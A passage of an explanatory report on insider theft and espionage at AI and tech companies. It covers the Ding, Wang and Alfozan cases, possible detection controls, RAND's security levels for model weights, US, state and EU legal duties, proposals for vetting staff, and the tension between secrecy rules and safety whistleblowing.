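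A company can also block transfers to personal accounts and devices, whatever the files contain. Ding removed the information that Google's software used to recognise confidential documents, but he still had to send the files to a personal account. Blocking such accounts would have stopped him on the first day. Google's staff use Google Drive for work, so the software would have to tell company accounts from personal ones. Blocking personal hard drives would have stopped Chen's backup, though not his photographs.

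Matching badge scans with network locations would have helped only in Ding's case, and only after his main uploads had ended. An intern first scanned Ding's badge on 4 December 2023, seven months later. An alert could have exposed Ding more than three weeks before Google suspended his access, perhaps in time to stop the download to his own computer. Google also automatically limited network access for employees travelling to China, according to the indictment, yet Ding uploaded 66 files while he was there.

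Banning outside phones and computers from the rooms where staff read sensitive documents can prevent the photographs that file monitoring misses. This works only if staff cannot open the same documents at their desks, which is practical for a small chip design team but not for documents that thousands of engineers consult every day. Staff might also copy information by hand if guards who collect phones overlook a pen and 12 sheets of paper.

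Prosecutors say Abdulrahman Alfozan hid a recorder behind a television in an OpenAI executive conference room on about 28 September 2026. A team that searches for surveillance equipment found it two days later, according to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026). The room had no security camera at the time. OpenAI added one, which recorded Alfozan looking behind the television, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). He had no authority to enter the room, so a door that opened only to authorised badges might have kept him out. The regular sweep worked well here, since investigators found no files on the device's memory card.

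Exit reviews happen after the copying, but they can still save time. Wang left Apple on 16 April 2018 and flew to China on 27 June. Apple found his activity in May, but a review on his last day would have given investigators ten weeks to act.

Google's best opportunity came on 8 December 2023, when its investigator accepted Ding's signed statement that he had deleted everything. If Google had searched his upload history that day, it would have found more than 1,000 files, about three weeks before the outside tip. The search needed no new technology because Google already had the logs. An employee just caught sending files to a private account is an obvious priority for such a search, even though searching every departing employee's full history would be expensive.

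### What Google and OpenAI have changed

Google told its staff in summer 2025 that it was restricting third-party applications and AI systems, Mint reported. If the restriction covers Apple Notes, it would have directly interfered with Ding's method. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the company would respond more in real time and that "open environments will become more constrained". Google also makes some engineers do their most sensitive work in rooms where outside computers and phones are banned. It has not said how many of the documents Ding took would now be available only in those rooms. The company says its controls have allowed thieves to be caught, but in Ding's case this took help from an outsider.

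OpenAI had begun tightening its controls by July 2025. Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, citing the Financial Times, describes fingerprint checks, fewer people with access to sensitive projects, and a rule that blocks outside connections unless someone approves them. Such a rule would have been effective against uploads like Ding's.

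Current and former staff have given a less reassuring account. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that five people told Reuters employees had warned managers for years about wide internal access. Anyone who could read OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that in August 2026 a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working.

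The delay has a commercial explanation. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. Each extra approval slows honest engineers every day, but the company may never notice a theft that the approval would have prevented.

### RAND's security levels

Much of the current vocabulary for AI security comes from a RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024). It catalogued 38 ways to attack a company that stores model weights and defined five security levels (SL) by the strongest attacker that each should stop:

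1. SL1 stops amateurs.
2. SL2 stops professionals making opportunistic attempts.
3. SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. SL4 stops routine operations by the most capable state hacking organisations.
5. SL5 stops the highest-priority operations of those same organisations.

RAND recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few tightly controlled systems and reducing the number of people who can access the weights. It judged SL5 unattainable at the time without help from national security agencies.

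Some of these measures depend on weight files being large. If a company limited each employee to one gigabyte of outgoing data a day, copying the compressed weights of Kimi K3, at 1.4 terabytes, would take nearly four years. The 40 gigabytes on Zhang's wife's laptop would take 40 days, and the 25-page schematic for which prosecutors charged him would take moments. A company could therefore protect its weights very well and still lose the documents that the prosecuted insiders took. RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights examined this problem, but training know-how has no set of security levels as familiar as the one for weights.

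Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends RAND security levels for models that reach certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic has applied its ASL-3 security standard since May 2025. The standard includes limits on data leaving the systems that hold model weights and a requirement that two people approve access to the weights.

Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research pointed out that Anthropic had narrowed the standard days before applying it, so that it no longer required protection against employees who already had access to systems that process weights. That is a large exception, since nearly all the known thieves used access that their employers had granted. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its whole safety policy and separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the industry. It gave SL5 as an example of something a single company could not achieve.

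### The legal duties that reach companies

Companies that fall outside the research security rules still have some legal duties to protect AI technology. Most of them concern model weights.

| Duty | What it protects | Does it cover design documents and training know-how? |
|---|---|---|
| US deemed export rule | Controlled technology and source code | Some chip designs; training methods less clearly |
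| California's SB 53 | Unreleased model weights | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Mainly model weights | No specific duty |
| EU code of practice, security chapter | Models and the infrastructure that holds them | Not as such |

#### Deemed exports

When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country. The company may need a licence for this "deemed export", and each application covers one person. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes that Chinese nationals have no equivalent to the exceptions for nationals of partner countries, and that the employee must stay away from the controlled work while officials decide on the application.

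This rule fits the material in the criminal cases better than the others do, because export controls have long covered technical information about some chips. It fits training know-how less easily, because export control law defines "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use an item, and it is often unclear which controlled item a training method would relate to.

The deemed export rule also does not apply to permanent residents. Ding became one in 2021, the year before his first upload, according to NDTV Profit. Alfozan had been one since September 2020, according to CNA's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*. Google and OpenAI therefore did not need a licence under the rule for either of them. Sending controlled files abroad could still have broken export law, but that prohibition takes effect only at the end of a theft, when the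 files leave the country.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department went much further with Anthropic. It required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use the Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Two weeks later the department allowed Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 without a licence, and on 30 June it lifted the controls.

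Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Commerce had previously treated remote use of software as outside export control if no technology or source code was transferred. The department had a reason to act, since the models could find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. But the order controlled the use of finished models, so it would not have stopped a data centre engineer from accessing design documents.

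#### State and European rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law lets each developer decide how strong that protection should be. It requires developers to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, so even the theft of a developer's best model by a foreign government would not by itself have to be reported.

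New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, largely follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a safety incident. Neither law requires a developer to protect a chip specification or a log of failed training runs.

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. The security chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Developers that sign it must plan for insider threats and run background checks on people who have or might obtain access to unreleased weights. Of these rules, this is the closest to a vetting requirement. The checks would probably not have covered Ding, unless his work on data centre software also gave him a way to reach the weights.

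The code exempts a model once a more capable one is available for anyone to download. Open-weight models are only a few months behind, so the duty to protect a particular model's weights may not last long. The model's training methods could stay valuable for longer, but the code does not protect them separately.

### Proposals to vet staff

The OpenAI arrest strengthened calls for closer checks on staff. Attorney General Todd Blanche called the alleged theft of such technology a serious threat to national security. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that both commercial and state-sponsored espionage were "realities" for AI companies, but he did not call this case state-sponsored, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. Alfozan's lawyer, William Pernik, stressed that prosecutors had charged his client under a recording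 law and not as a foreign agent, and urged people not to draw conclusions from Alfozan's Saudi nationality, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man*.

Companies can decline the government's existing offer of help. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to secure advanced AI. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence and "assisting with personnel vetting". The memorandum does not require engineers to disclose foreign jobs.

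Just Security's article proposes a system based on what each employee can reach:

- Most staff would face only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists.
- People who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would answer questions about travel, business and continuing contacts in countries of concern.
- The few who could move weights or disable a model's safeguards would undergo continuous checks similar to those for a security clearance.

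Access is a better basis for vetting staff than nationality. A check of foreign nationals would have missed Anthony Levandowski, who took Google's files to another company in California. But the proposed vetting levels again focus on models and weights, so an engineer like Ding might receive only a light check unless the company also counted infrastructure designs as sensitive.

A check before hiring would not have found Ding's contact with a recruiter in China, because Google hired him in 2019 and the contact began in August 2020. Repeated checks after he was hired might have found his position at Rongshu. His employment agreement prohibited outside work related to Google's business, but Google relied on him to report any such work.

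Alfozan's foreign ties were partly public. He was listed as a venture partner at a firm in Riyadh, and he had said on a podcast that he hoped to return to Saudi Arabia eventually. Many immigrants have similar plans and business contacts, so neither fact would have justified refusing him a job.

False alarms are a general problem for vetting. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, ten of whom would steal secrets, and its checks flag eight of the ten but also 5% of everyone else. Of the roughly 258 people flagged, only about 3% would be thieves. The company could reasonably respond by watching sensitive transfers more closely, but not by dismissing all 258. If the checks relied heavily on ties to China, most of the innocent people flagged would probably be of Chinese descent, and hiring would show the same disparities already seen in prosecutions.

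Supporters of stricter checks reply that a theft could harm the whole country, while companies mostly consider their own losses. Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, argued in Mint's *AI national security threat* that a rival can learn a lot from a company's plans and partners without stealing a whole model. She is right that protecting model weights is not enough, but her concern about foreign nationals is harder to turn into a useful rule because the industry depends on them heavily. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad.

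Excluding these researchers could cause the leakage it was meant to prevent, since many would take their skills to foreign competitors. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, calls sweeping or nationality-based restrictions on research "strategic self-harm". It supports tighter controls in clearly defined sensitive areas, so its position is closer to Just Security's than to either extreme.

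State employment law also complicates background checks. A California employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate's background must disclose the inquiry and let the candidate request the report. Lyons, the former CIA officer, told the Senate that companies should not have to share a counterintelligence assessment with the person it concerns. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. That would protect intelligence sources, but an engineer who lost a job because of a mistaken assessment would have little chance to correct it.

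Companies could also require engineers to disclose outside positions, as researchers must for federal awards. An engineer who hid a post in Beijing would then be breaking a clear rule, even if nobody could prove a theft. Such a rule would have given Google grounds to dismiss Ding in 2022, but only if it had checked his answers. If disclosure became a legal duty, prosecutors might also charge engineers for failing to disclose foreign ties, as they charged academics under the China Initiative.

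### Secrecy rules and safety disclosures

Rules that stop staff from passing information to a competitor can also stop them from warning outsiders about danger. On 9 October 2026, the day of Alfozan's arrest, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company alleged a "significant breach of trust" and violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026). OpenAI said the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns or speaking out.

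The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak told the Associated Press that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three warned that the abrupt firings could make researchers feel less able to raise concerns. Later that month, 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

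Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule on handling information while doing what they thought their work with METR required. OpenAI has not published what they shared, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was a trade secret, a safety finding or both. Either way, other employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator have a strong reason to keep quiet.

Existing legal protections would not clearly help in such a dispute. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to state or federal authorities, or to suitable people inside the company. Neither law lists a private evaluator such as METR. A company could reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in writing what its researchers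 may share with each evaluator and who settles doubtful cases. This would add little risk to secrecy, since the evaluator could sign the same confidentiality terms as an employee.

Secrecy can also conceal poor security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote the essay *Lock down the labs*, said OpenAI fired him after he raised concerns with its board about the company's defences against foreign spies. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that OpenAI denied this was the reason and disagreed with his description of its security. When he complained, the public did not know that a hacker had already copied technical discussions from the company's internal forum.
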